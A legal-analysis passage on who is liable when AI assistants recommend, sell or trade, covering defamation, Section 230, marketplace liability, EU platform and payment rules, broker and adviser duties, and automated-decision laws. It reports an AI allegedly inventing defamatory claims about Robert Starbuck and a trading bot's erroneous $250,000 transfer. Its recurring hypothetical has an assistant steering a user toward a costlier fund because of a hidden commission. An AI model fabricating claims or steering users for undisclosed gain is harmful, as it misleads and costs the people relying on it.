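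Robert Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation, alleging that its AI tools invented 22 damaging statements about him, some accusing him of serious crimes. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit but did not rely on Section 230. Its three arguments concerned damages, whether anyone else had received the statements, and Google's state of mind. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (July 2026), Judge Adams rejected all three. Starbuck says that he sent Google's legal department two written notices before any of the 22 statements appeared. The judge thought it possible that the responsible staff had known about the problem and done nothing.

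The ruling applied Delaware's very low standard for letting a case begin. One allegation the judge accepted for this purpose came from the AI's own output, which said it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck. Starbuck will need better evidence later, because a figure from a chatbot accused of making things up is unreliable.

### Choosing which content to show

An assistant can also steer people by choosing what content from other people to show them. The broadest American ruling against a platform on this point concerns ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. TikTok's algorithm recommended her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died trying it. In August 2024, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims about the recommendation.

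In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, Judge Shwartz (2024) relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the previous month, in which the Supreme Court described a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression, protected by the First Amendment. Shwartz concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore also its own speech under Section 230, although other people had made the videos. This is awkward for AI companies that invoke the First Amendment, as Character.AI did in the *Garcia* case, because firmly claiming a chatbot's answers as the company's own speech makes it harder to argue under Section 230 that they are somebody else's information.

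Shwartz limited the ruling to videos that TikTok had promoted without any specific request. If Nylah had found the video through search, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. Ana's provider would compare its assistant to a search engine because she asked where to invest her savings, but an assistant that names one fund because of a commission is responding to the commission as well as to her question.

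Courts disagree about *Anderson*. Shwartz acknowledged that the ruling might depart from earlier decisions in several circuits, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a New York appeals court rejected its approach in July 2025. Some Ninth Circuit judges sided with *Anderson*'s reasoning in April 2026, according to AEI, a think tank. In August, Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide how far Section 230 reaches (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026), but the Court has not ruled.

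Also in August, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, treat this as a severe loss for platforms because the law's main practical value was ending weak cases early. A company whose Section 230 defense is rejected at the start may now have to defend the whole case before it can appeal.

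### When a marketplace counts as the seller

Section 230 gives a marketplace less protection when the complaint is about a product rather than its description. Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant for a replacement laptop battery, clicks "Buy", and the battery explodes. In most states, the shop can be held liable for a defective product, as can the manufacturer. Ana's lawyer would argue that the assistant's provider was part of the shop and is therefore liable too.

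The facts are close to those of *Bolger v. Amazon*, which a California appeals court decided in 2020. Angela Bolger bought a laptop battery on Amazon from a seller listed as "E-Life", a name used by a Hong Kong company. She alleged that the battery exploded and burned her badly. The Hong Kong company never appeared in court. Amazon argued that it had only provided a service, but the court held that it could be strictly liable like an ordinary retailer, whether one called it a retailer, a distributor or "merely a facilitator".

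The court relied on the fact that Amazon had stored the battery, provided the listing, taken the payment and shipped the battery in its own packaging. Amazon had also set the seller's terms, charged fees and made the seller communicate with customers through Amazon. The court added that Amazon could pressure sellers to make their goods safer and could spread the cost of injuries among its customers. Section 230 did not protect Amazon because the claim depended on its role in supplying the battery, not on anything it had published.

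Courts elsewhere have reached the opposite result on similar facts. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party had sold through Amazon. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never held title (legal ownership). In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court applying Maryland law ruled for Amazon on the same ground after a headlamp allegedly started a house fire.

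The title rule is easy to apply, but it means a marketplace can control almost everything about a sale and still avoid liability through its contract with the seller. California's approach accounts for that control but leaves companies less certain about when they count as sellers. The table applies the facts in *Bolger* to two kinds of shopping assistant.

| Fact | Amazon in *Bolger* | Assistant that sends Ana to a shop | Assistant with checkout in the chat |
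|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Took it | No part | Collects it or passes it on |
| Listing | Controlled its format | Writes its own description | Writes its own description |
| Delivery | Stored and shipped the battery | No part | Usually no part |
| Customer contact | Controlled it | Ends at the link | May handle questions and returns |
| Fee | Charged the seller | Possibly a commission | Possibly a commission |
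| Title | Never held it | Never holds it | Never holds it |

An assistant that sends Ana to a shop looks more like a magazine with paid links than like Amazon, and even a California court would probably not treat its provider as the seller. The answer is less clear if Ana can check out in the chat, although the assistant is less involved in the sale when a protocol passes the order to the merchant's own checkout. In California, a platform doesn't have to handle delivery to face a strict liability claim. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another appeals court allowed such a claim over a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly to the buyer.

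A provider would face the greatest legal risk if it took the payment, controlled contact with the customer and chose the product. Amazon gave Bolger many batteries to choose from, whereas an assistant may give Ana only one. That makes the assistant more influential than an ordinary listing, but influencing a purchase is not the same as distributing the product, and a court might well treat a bad recommendation as a matter for negligence law. Under the title rule used in Texas, none of this would make the provider a seller.

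### Neutral hosts in the European Union

European law starts with a similar distinction but relies more on what the intermediary knows. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for that information if it does not know the information is illegal. Once the company knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access to it. For damages claims, the company loses this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

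A host can also lose the exemption by taking too active a role. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's top court considered a cosmetics company's complaint about counterfeit and other unauthorized goods sold on eBay. eBay did not lose its exemption by storing sellers' offers, setting the terms of service and charging fees. It could lose the exemption if it helped sellers by optimizing the presentation of particular offers or promoting them, because a company that gives such help knows about or controls the offers and is no longer neutral.

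That description fits an AI tool that rewrites sellers' listings, and it fits a paid recommendation even better. But the same court held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that a platform does not gain knowledge of particular illegal videos merely by automatically recommending videos that match users' interests. A provider would say that its assistant matches funds to savers in the same way, though the $500 commission weakens that comparison.

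The exemption does not fit an assistant's own sentences in any case, since it protects information provided by a user of the service. The seller may have supplied the page about the fund, but nobody asked the provider to store a recommendation written for Ana. Even without the exemption, a company would be liable only if Ana had a claim under national law, such as one for careless advice.

Article 6 has a further exception for marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. A marketplace cannot use the exemption against a consumer-protection claim if it presents the sale in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or someone under its control, is the seller. It risks losing the exemption if it hides the trader's name until after the purchase or sells the trader's goods under its own brand. An assistant could create the same impression by offering to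 order a battery "for you" and confirming the order under its own logo, with the merchant's name behind a link.

The new Product Liability Directive uses the same test. An injured buyer can ask a marketplace that looked like the seller to identify the manufacturer or another business in the EU that is liable for the product. If the marketplace does not answer within a month, it can be liable itself. European law has thus adopted part of *Bolger*, but a marketplace can avoid liability by making clear who is selling and keeping records of its traders.

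### Deceptive interfaces and recommender systems

The Digital Services Act also regulates how a platform presents choices, even when everything it hosts is legal. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include giving one option more prominence, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making it harder to cancel a service than to join it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about whether it had verified an account.

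Under Article 27, platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling. If a commission were one of the main criteria behind Ana's recommendation, the provider would have to disclose it. But a sentence in the terms and conditions would probably have little effect, since most people in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book even with a label in front of them.

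These rules have two gaps that matter for assistants. They apply to platforms that spread users' information to the public, and a chatbot that talks with users privately does not clearly qualify. Article 25 also does not apply where the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices does, and that directive covers most dealings between businesses and consumers. So Ana's lawyer would probably start with the older directive, which forbids traders to omit material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision.

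### Fraud that the victim authorized

Payment fraud is the clearest example of a duty that applies even when the victim makes the transaction. In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Under ordinary law, the bank is normally not liable for the loss because it did what its customer asked.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp v. Barclays Bank* (2023) that a bank owes no duty to question a clear payment instruction from its own customer, even if it has reason to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. Fiona Philipp had Barclays send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates because she and her husband believed they were helping a fraud investigation. The court left any change to this rule to Parliament and the regulators.

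Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, if the money moves between UK accounts through the main bank-transfer systems. The Payment Systems Regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 a claim but set it at £85,000, which it expected to cover more than 99% of claims. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and normally have five business days to pay, though they can pause that deadline while they investigate.

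The victim's conduct still matters, but much less than it would in a negligence claim. A firm can refuse to pay if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about that payment. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and the firm must pay even a grossly negligent customer if vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Ana's 20% or 49% share of fault, which would have reduced her damages in an American court, would not reduce her reimbursement here.

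If Ana lived in Britain and sent £50,000 by bank transfer to a fraudulent fund, her bank and the fund's bank would each owe about £25,000. If the fund were genuine but expensive, she would get nothing, because the rules exclude ordinary disputes with a seller. They also exclude card payments and transfers abroad, so Philipp would have no claim under them today.

The early results are good for victims. According to the regulator, firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible cases in the first nine months of the new rules, or about £112 million. In 2023, when many banks followed a voluntary code, the figure was 67%, though the two sets of cases are not identical. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, which does not support critics' warning that people who expected a refund would become careless. But losses rose by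 12%, and neither figure isolates the effect of the rules.

Payment firms bear the entire cost, although most of these frauds start online. Banks complain that social media companies profit from fraudulent ads and have too little reason to remove them. The same objection would apply to an AI assistant's provider. In the British version of Ana's case, two banks would pay for a fraud the assistant recommended, while the provider would keep its commission unless someone sued.

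In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that will make online platforms bear part of the cost of some payment fraud. If a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and tricks the customer into approving a payment, the bank will have to refund the full amount, as long as the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. An online platform will then have to compensate the bank if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. Very large platforms and search engines will also have to check that companies advertising financial services are authorized to offer them. The regulation has a long transition period, so platforms do not yet owe anything under it.

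The platform's liability is narrower than the British banks' because a platform owes nothing under this rule unless someone has warned it. Similarly, a host without knowledge keeps its exemption under the Digital Services Act. The rule also covers only refunds for fraud in which someone impersonated the customer's bank, so a fake investment fund would usually fall outside it. The check on advertisers would be more useful to Ana, since it could remove an unauthorized fund before anyone recommended it to her. That check would apply to a seller who pays for a place in a chatbot's answers only if the law treats the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine.

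## Financial rules for recommending and executing

Investment law applies earlier than Britain's refund rules, which apply after a customer has sent the money. This is because regulators have long divided the investment business into separate jobs, each with its own duties: giving information, recommending, arranging deals, taking orders, executing them and holding customers' assets. A firm that recommends an investment can owe duties for that alone, even if the customer places the order. If the rules cover the provider, Ana's final click therefore protects it less than it would in a negligence case.

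### When a broker makes a recommendation

American law defines a broker as anyone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. Brokers must normally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since June 30, 2020, they have also had to follow Regulation Best Interest when they recommend a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer, meaning a person investing for personal or household purposes. The rule does not apply to an order that was the customer's own idea.

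The SEC declined to write a fixed definition of "recommendation". In its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2019), it asks whether a communication could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation. Explaining diversification or estimating someone's retirement needs is education, unless the firm also suggests buying a particular investment.

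*Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), from NASD, the brokerage industry's self-regulator at the time, applied this test to online tools and gave examples of which ones make recommendations. A search tool that customers direct themselves generally does not, even if it ranks funds by criteria they choose. A tool that takes a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returns a list of specific securities to buy does. A firm also makes a recommendation when it mines data about a customer's online activity and then sends her investment suggestions.

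The assistant's message to Ana clearly counts as a recommendation under this test, because it named one fund for her. A line saying "this is not financial advice" would not help the provider, because NASD warned that a disclaimer cannot remove the duty when the message would reasonably look like a recommendation.

A bare list of funds would be harder to classify. The search-tool example assumes that the firm does not control the results to favor certain securities. If the assistant left the 0.1% fund off its list because only the other fund paid a commission, the provider could not rely on that example, even though the assistant had not explicitly recommended anything.

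### What the broker then owes

Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in the customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation, without placing its interests ahead of hers. The broker must disclose the important facts about its fees and conflicts of interest in writing by the time it makes the recommendation. It must also use reasonable care to understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the investment suits this customer's interests. It needs written policies for dealing with conflicts and complying with the rest of the rule.

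For Ana, the duty of care matters most. The SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*, a staff bulletin, adds that firms should consider reasonably available alternatives. A broker need not find the best fund, but it would need a good reason, other than the commission, to recommend a fund that costs 20 times as much as a similar one it could offer.

Some commenters wanted a stricter rule, under which brokers would give advice "without regard to" their own interests. Others replied that this would amount to banning conflicts of interest, along with some forms of pay and some products. The SEC sided with the second group, so a broker can accept the $500 commission as long as the broker does not put it ahead of Ana's interests.

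The conflict-of-interest rules also fit AI badly. A broker must reduce conflicts that give an individual employee an incentive to put their own or the firm's interests first, such as a bonus for selling the 2% fund. A model isn't paid, so if the company itself keeps the $500, this part of the rule generally requires the company only to disclose or eliminate the conflict. The duty of care still applies, but proving a breach means examining why the model recommended the fund. In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts in technology that puts the firm's interests first, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

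Ana could not sue a broker simply for breaking Regulation Best Interest, because the rule creates no new private right of action (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release*, 2019). The SEC could punish the broker, and Ana could still claim negligence, probably in arbitration, citing the rule as evidence of what a careful broker does.

### Investment advisers

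The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes brokers whose advice is incidental to their brokerage work and who receive no special pay for it. An adviser owes a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty.

The two standards are similar when the advice is given and differ mainly afterwards. An adviser's duty generally covers the whole relationship the client agreed to, including monitoring where that is part of the service, while a broker has no duty to keep watching the account unless it agrees to. If the 0.1% fund had opened a month after Ana bought the other one, an adviser managing her savings might have had to tell her, but a broker that had made a single recommendation would not have.

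The SEC considered holding brokers to the same standard as advisers but decided against it, partly because it feared fewer firms would then offer to charge by the transaction. Customers who trade rarely might have paid more.

An AI provider could try to rely on the act's exception for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that investment newsletters did not make their publisher an adviser, because every subscriber got the same impersonal advice. Ana's assistant is not much like a newsletter, because it answered a question about her own savings. Its provider also earns money from the sale. The provider of a general chatbot with a flat monthly price and no deal with any fund company has a better argument that it is not in the business of selling investment advice, although the chatbot might give Ana exactly the same answer.

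Ana would recover little under the act even if the provider is an adviser. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed clients to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they had paid under it, but not their investment losses. Ana paid the provider nothing for the advice, since the seller paid the provider its $500.

### Personal recommendations and execution-only orders in Europe

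The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, makes a similar distinction. A firm gives investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation, which means that it recommends a transaction in a particular investment and either presents it as suitable for the client or bases the recommendation on her circumstances. The firm must first find out about her knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. It must also consider whether an equivalent product would meet her needs, taking cost into account. Before the transaction, it must normally explain to her in writing why the advice suits her.

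At the other extreme, a firm providing an execution-only service carries out an order for a simple product without checking whether it is right for the client. Most ordinary funds count as simple. For complex products, a firm that gives no advice must still ask whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn her if she does not.

A firm can skip these checks only if the client asked for the service on her own initiative. According to the directive's preamble, she did not if she was responding to a personalized message meant to influence her toward a specific investment. Ana's order would fail that test. If she had picked the same fund from a public price table and sent the order to a broker, it would pass, and nobody would have to check whether a 2% charge made sense for her.

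### Interfaces that prepare a trade for the user to sign

The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), issued on April 13, covers software that prepares a transaction and leaves the last step to the user. It concerns crypto asset securities, such as shares or bonds that exist as digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared transaction record.

The user keeps the tokens in a "self-custodial" wallet, so only she has the private key, the secret code needed to move them. She tells the interface what to buy or sell, how much and at what price. The interface turns her instructions into commands the blockchain can read, and may show her possible routes for the trade and their costs. She then signs the commands with her key, and her wallet sends them. Her signature is a final click in the strictest sense, because the provider cannot make the trade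 without it.

Providers of such interfaces might be brokers, since they help people trade and usually charge for each transaction. The staff will not object to providers staying unregistered, but only if they meet twelve conditions. The table groups the main ones.

| Subject | What the provider may do | What the provider may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | Advertise the interface | Solicit specific trades |
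| Advice | Offer educational material and market data | Recommend investments, or call a route "best price" or "most reliable" |
| Choice of route | Set default trading venues | Hide other available routes, or prevent sorting by factors such as price or speed |
| Discretion | Use software that follows objective rules disclosed in advance | Make decisions about the trade beyond the functions the staff describe |
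| Custody and execution | Prepare commands for the user to sign | Hold or have access to her assets, route orders or execute trades |
| Pay | Charge the user a flat fee or fixed percentage | Charge more for some products or routes, or take payment from others for her trades |

The provider must also prominently disclose its fees, conflicts of interest, default settings and security measures, and tell users that it is not registered with the SEC for this activity. If it owns one of the trading venues, it must say so and connect to that venue on the same terms as outside interfaces.

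The statement gives providers limited protection. It represents the views of one division's staff and has no legal force, and the commission neither approved nor disapproved it. Unless the commission acts, the staff will treat it as withdrawn after five years, in April 2031. It covers only broker registration, so it does not protect against fraud claims. In *SEC Staff Issues Statement On Broker-Dealer Registration For Crypto Asset Securities*, the lawyer Koster (2026) adds that it leaves open when an interface must register as an exchange, and that the rules on neutral pay and commentary may be hard to apply.

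### Why the exemption depends on not steering

A signature proves that the user authorized a trade but does not show where the idea came from, which is mostly what the conditions address. Nearly every way of steering described earlier has a matching condition. The provider must let users see other routes, re-sort the list and change the defaults, and it must avoid praising any option. The pay condition removes much of the motive to steer, because a provider that earns the same whatever the user buys gains little by pushing one token over another.

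In the fund experiment, the bank's chatbot swayed many investors even though they made the final choice themselves. An exemption based only on who makes the final choice would have covered the chatbot.

Ana's assistant differs most plainly from an exempt interface in how its provider is paid. If her fund were a crypto asset security, an exempt provider could charge her 1%, or $500, for preparing the order, as long as it also charged 1% for the cheaper fund. It would lose the exemption if the seller paid it the same $500. Ana might pay more under the permitted arrangement, but the provider would have no financial reason to favor either fund.

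Under these conditions, the provider still has some influence over users because it chooses the defaults. The staff responds by requiring objective criteria, regular reviews and disclosure of conflicts, which is weaker than making users choose for themselves. A provider that charges a percentage fee also earns more when people trade more, whatever they trade.

A chatbot would have trouble qualifying even if it never recommended anything. The software that prepares the trade must follow rules that outsiders can verify, and nobody can yet extract such rules from a large language model. A developer might avoid this problem by using the model only to explain terms and leaving the trade to ordinary code.

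### The ruling on Coinbase's wallet

In *SEC v. Coinbase* (March 2024), a federal judge in New York had already dismissed a claim about a similar product, while letting most of the case continue. The SEC had sued Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, in 2023, claiming among other things that its self-custodial wallet app made it an unregistered broker. The app linked users to outside trading platforms, compared prices and charged 1% of each trade.

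The judge weighed factors that courts use to identify brokers, including soliciting investors, earning pay from each transaction, handling customers' money, taking or routing orders, negotiating, and giving advice. Several were missing because the SEC had not alleged that the wallet recommended investments, negotiated terms or held customers' funds. The judge held that comparing prices was not a recommendation and that a commission did not by itself make Coinbase a broker. The wallet supplied the technical means to trade, but the user alone controlled the assets and decided what to trade. In a footnote, the judge added that facilitation, or bringing parties together, was not enough to require registration.

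The ruling would not help Ana's provider much, even if the provider quoted that footnote, because her assistant gave advice and the provider earned money from the seller when she followed it.

The ruling and the staff statement mostly agree but use different tests. The court weighed all the factors together, so a provider could win despite one unfavorable factor, while the staff expect a provider to meet every condition that applies to it. A provider whose interface labeled one route "best price" would lose the staff's assurance but might still win in court. No appeals court reviewed the wallet ruling, because the SEC dropped the whole case in February 2025.

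### What trading firms tell their customers in 2026

Some AI agents go beyond this kind of interface and place trades. In 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent to a separate trading account. LexBlog reports that the agent can see the positions and history in all of a customer's accounts but can trade only with the money in the separate one. Customers can review each action beforehand or let the agent trade without asking. In both cases, under Robinhood's disclosures, the agent's investment decisions count as the customer's own and the customer bears the losses.

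A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni (*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, 2026) that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and what the agents do. Other brokers, including ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro, also let customers connect AI agents. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip.

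The brokers have a reasonable case, because the customer chose the agent, gave it instructions and decided how much money it could use, while the broker may know nothing about how it works. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that a person who gives an agent permission is as responsible as if they had made the trade themselves. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou instead expects responsibility to depend on capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. On that view, a broker that could have blocked an absurd order would bear more responsibility.

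Contracts cannot settle the matter entirely, because federal securities law voids any term in which a customer waives a broker's compliance with it. But that helps a customer only if the broker owed the duty. When an outside agent picks the investment, the broker can argue that it only received an order and made no recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest does not apply. The agent's developer did something much closer to recommending, but may not be registered as a broker or an adviser. Dividing the work between two companies can therefore leave the customer with advice from an unregulated firm.

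### What regulators have left open

American regulators have not closed that gap. According to LexBlog, it is unsettled whether a system that recommends or makes trades by itself is legally giving investment advice and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool to customers. It is also unclear when connecting an agent to the market makes a company a broker. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

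The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which succeeded NASD, has mostly told brokers to apply existing rules. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where a human should oversee an agent, how to track its decisions and how to restrict what it can do. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* stresses that its observations create no new requirements. Existing rules can still require more of a firm as its software does more. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that duties to supervise and keep records change once a system can act rather than only generate content. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA again called for tighter controls on AI in December 2026, in its report for the coming year. All this guidance is for FINRA's member firms,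 so it does not apply to a chatbot company that is not a broker.

European regulators have focused on the trading itself. The EU's markets authority published a briefing in February on AI-based algorithmic trading, but Adoni finds that it does not settle how the rules apply to customers' agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is unrealistic for a human to approve each action at the speed these agents trade, and the Bank is considering kill switches and circuit breakers. These could stop a runaway agent but would not prevent a slow, sensible-looking purchase of an overpriced fund.

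### Ana's order before and after the click

Suppose the law does cover Ana's provider. This is likely in the United States, because the provider recommends specific funds, helps with the order and earns a commission on each sale. The table separates the duties the provider would owe her before she clicked from those it would owe only if its AI placed the order.

| Regime | Before Ana clicks | Added if the AI places the order |
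|---|---|---|
| American broker rules | Disclose the charges and the commission; have a reasonable basis for recommending the 2% fund | Seek the best terms reasonably available; get written authority before trading at its own discretion |
| Advisers Act | Give careful, loyal advice and disclose the commission fully | Seek the best terms when it chooses the broker |
| EU investment law | Check suitability, consider cheaper equivalents and explain the advice in writing | Seek the best result; follow portfolio-management rules if it trades at its own discretion |
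| SEC staff statement | No exemption, because the assistant recommends | No exemption, because it also executes |

Some of the duties in the last column exist even when Ana places the order herself, but another firm owes them. Whichever broker receives her order must try to execute it well. If the AI bought the fund without her permission, she could also complain that the trade was unauthorized, which is much simpler than complaining of bad advice.

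The execution duties would do almost nothing to prevent her loss. American mutual funds generally trade once a day at a price based on the value of what they own, so a broker could carry out her order perfectly and she would still pay 2% a year and 5% to leave. The duties about disclosure, cost and alternatives could have saved her the money, and they all arise when the assistant names the fund.

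## When a recommendation counts as the decision

Ana made the final click on her own order, but when a bank, employer, landlord or hospital uses AI to decide something about a person, one of its employees makes that click. Suppose Ana applies for a $10,000 loan. Software scores her application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer clicks "Decline".

The bank cannot deny that it made a decision, but it can deny that the decision was automated, because the officer was free to ignore the software. The software's developer can say that it only gave advice. Lawmakers and judges have therefore had to settle how much a recommendation must matter before special rules apply or the developer shares responsibility, and they have reached different answers. A business can try to avoid most of these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

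### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", it seems that a lender could avoid this rule by involving a human at any point.

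A woman identified as OQ tested that reading in Germany. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit information agency that scores how likely people are to repay based on how similar people have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

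In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges considered the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The score was solely automated because software alone had produced it. It also significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

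The judges in effect moved the decision from the bank to SCHUFA. A bank employee might have read OQ's application, but that did not help SCHUFA, because nobody at the bank had taken part in the scoring. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Such scoring is now prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

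The same court dealt with trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

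According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, the ruling rests on a factual finding about what banks do with SCHUFA's scores. The same score might therefore count as a decision at a bank that follows it but not at one that treats it as one item among many. Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score is difficult, because Ana would see only her own refusal, while the lenders have the figures that show how closely their decisions follow the scores.

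A bank that calculates its own scores has a better chance of arguing that its loan officer made the decision. But EU data protection regulators have said in guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic.

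### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for a list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has finished, flagging departures from earlier decisions for a human to review, or preparing for an assessment.

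The exemption could cover software that translated Ana's bank statements but not software that scored her, because systems that profile people are always excluded. Profiling includes using people's data to evaluate their finances or reliability. Without that exclusion, a provider could describe a credit score as preparation for the bank's assessment, much as SCHUFA did.

The provider classifies its own system before selling it and must document its reasons. Regulators can ask for the documents and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Classification depends mainly on what the system is for, so credit-scoring software would not be exempt just because a loan officer approves each score. Software that summarizes Ana's file is harder to classify. A summary that opens with a missed payment and omits that she was in hospital that month may influence the officer as much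 as a score would.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Under the agreed timetable, the duties apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

### Material influence in Colorado

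Colorado law uses almost the same phrase as EU law but applies it to what happened in a particular decision. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect. The new law covers decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

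Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If the decision goes against the person, the business using the tool has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the tool played. The person can then ask for a human review, which the business must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output.

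The law would not cover Ana's original purchase, because it concerns decisions that others make about a person and expressly excludes advertising and "differentiated product recommendations". It also excludes consumer chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. This exclusion probably would not apply if a bank officer pasted Ana's application into a general chatbot, because the officer would intend to use the answer in deciding on her loan.

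The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, proposed two standards for proving material influence. Under both, a score or recommendation about a person would be presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The business could then try to rebut the presumption.

The standards differ in what the business must show. Suppose the loan officer read Ana's tax returns, looked at the score and refused the loan. Under Standard 1, the score counts unless its effect was trivial, and the bank's best evidence would be a note showing that the officer had reached a conclusion before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the score counts only if it was a substantial factor. The bank could rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently analyzed substantial other information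 that supported the refusal, understood it and had authority to decide.

Byte Back (2026), a law blog, expects businesses to escape the law more easily under Standard 2, which the state adopted in an interim draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomes the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, but wants the state to stop triggering the presumption whenever the outcome is consistent with the tool's recommendation. Crenshaw argues that this trigger confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a careful officer independently agrees with an accurate tool.

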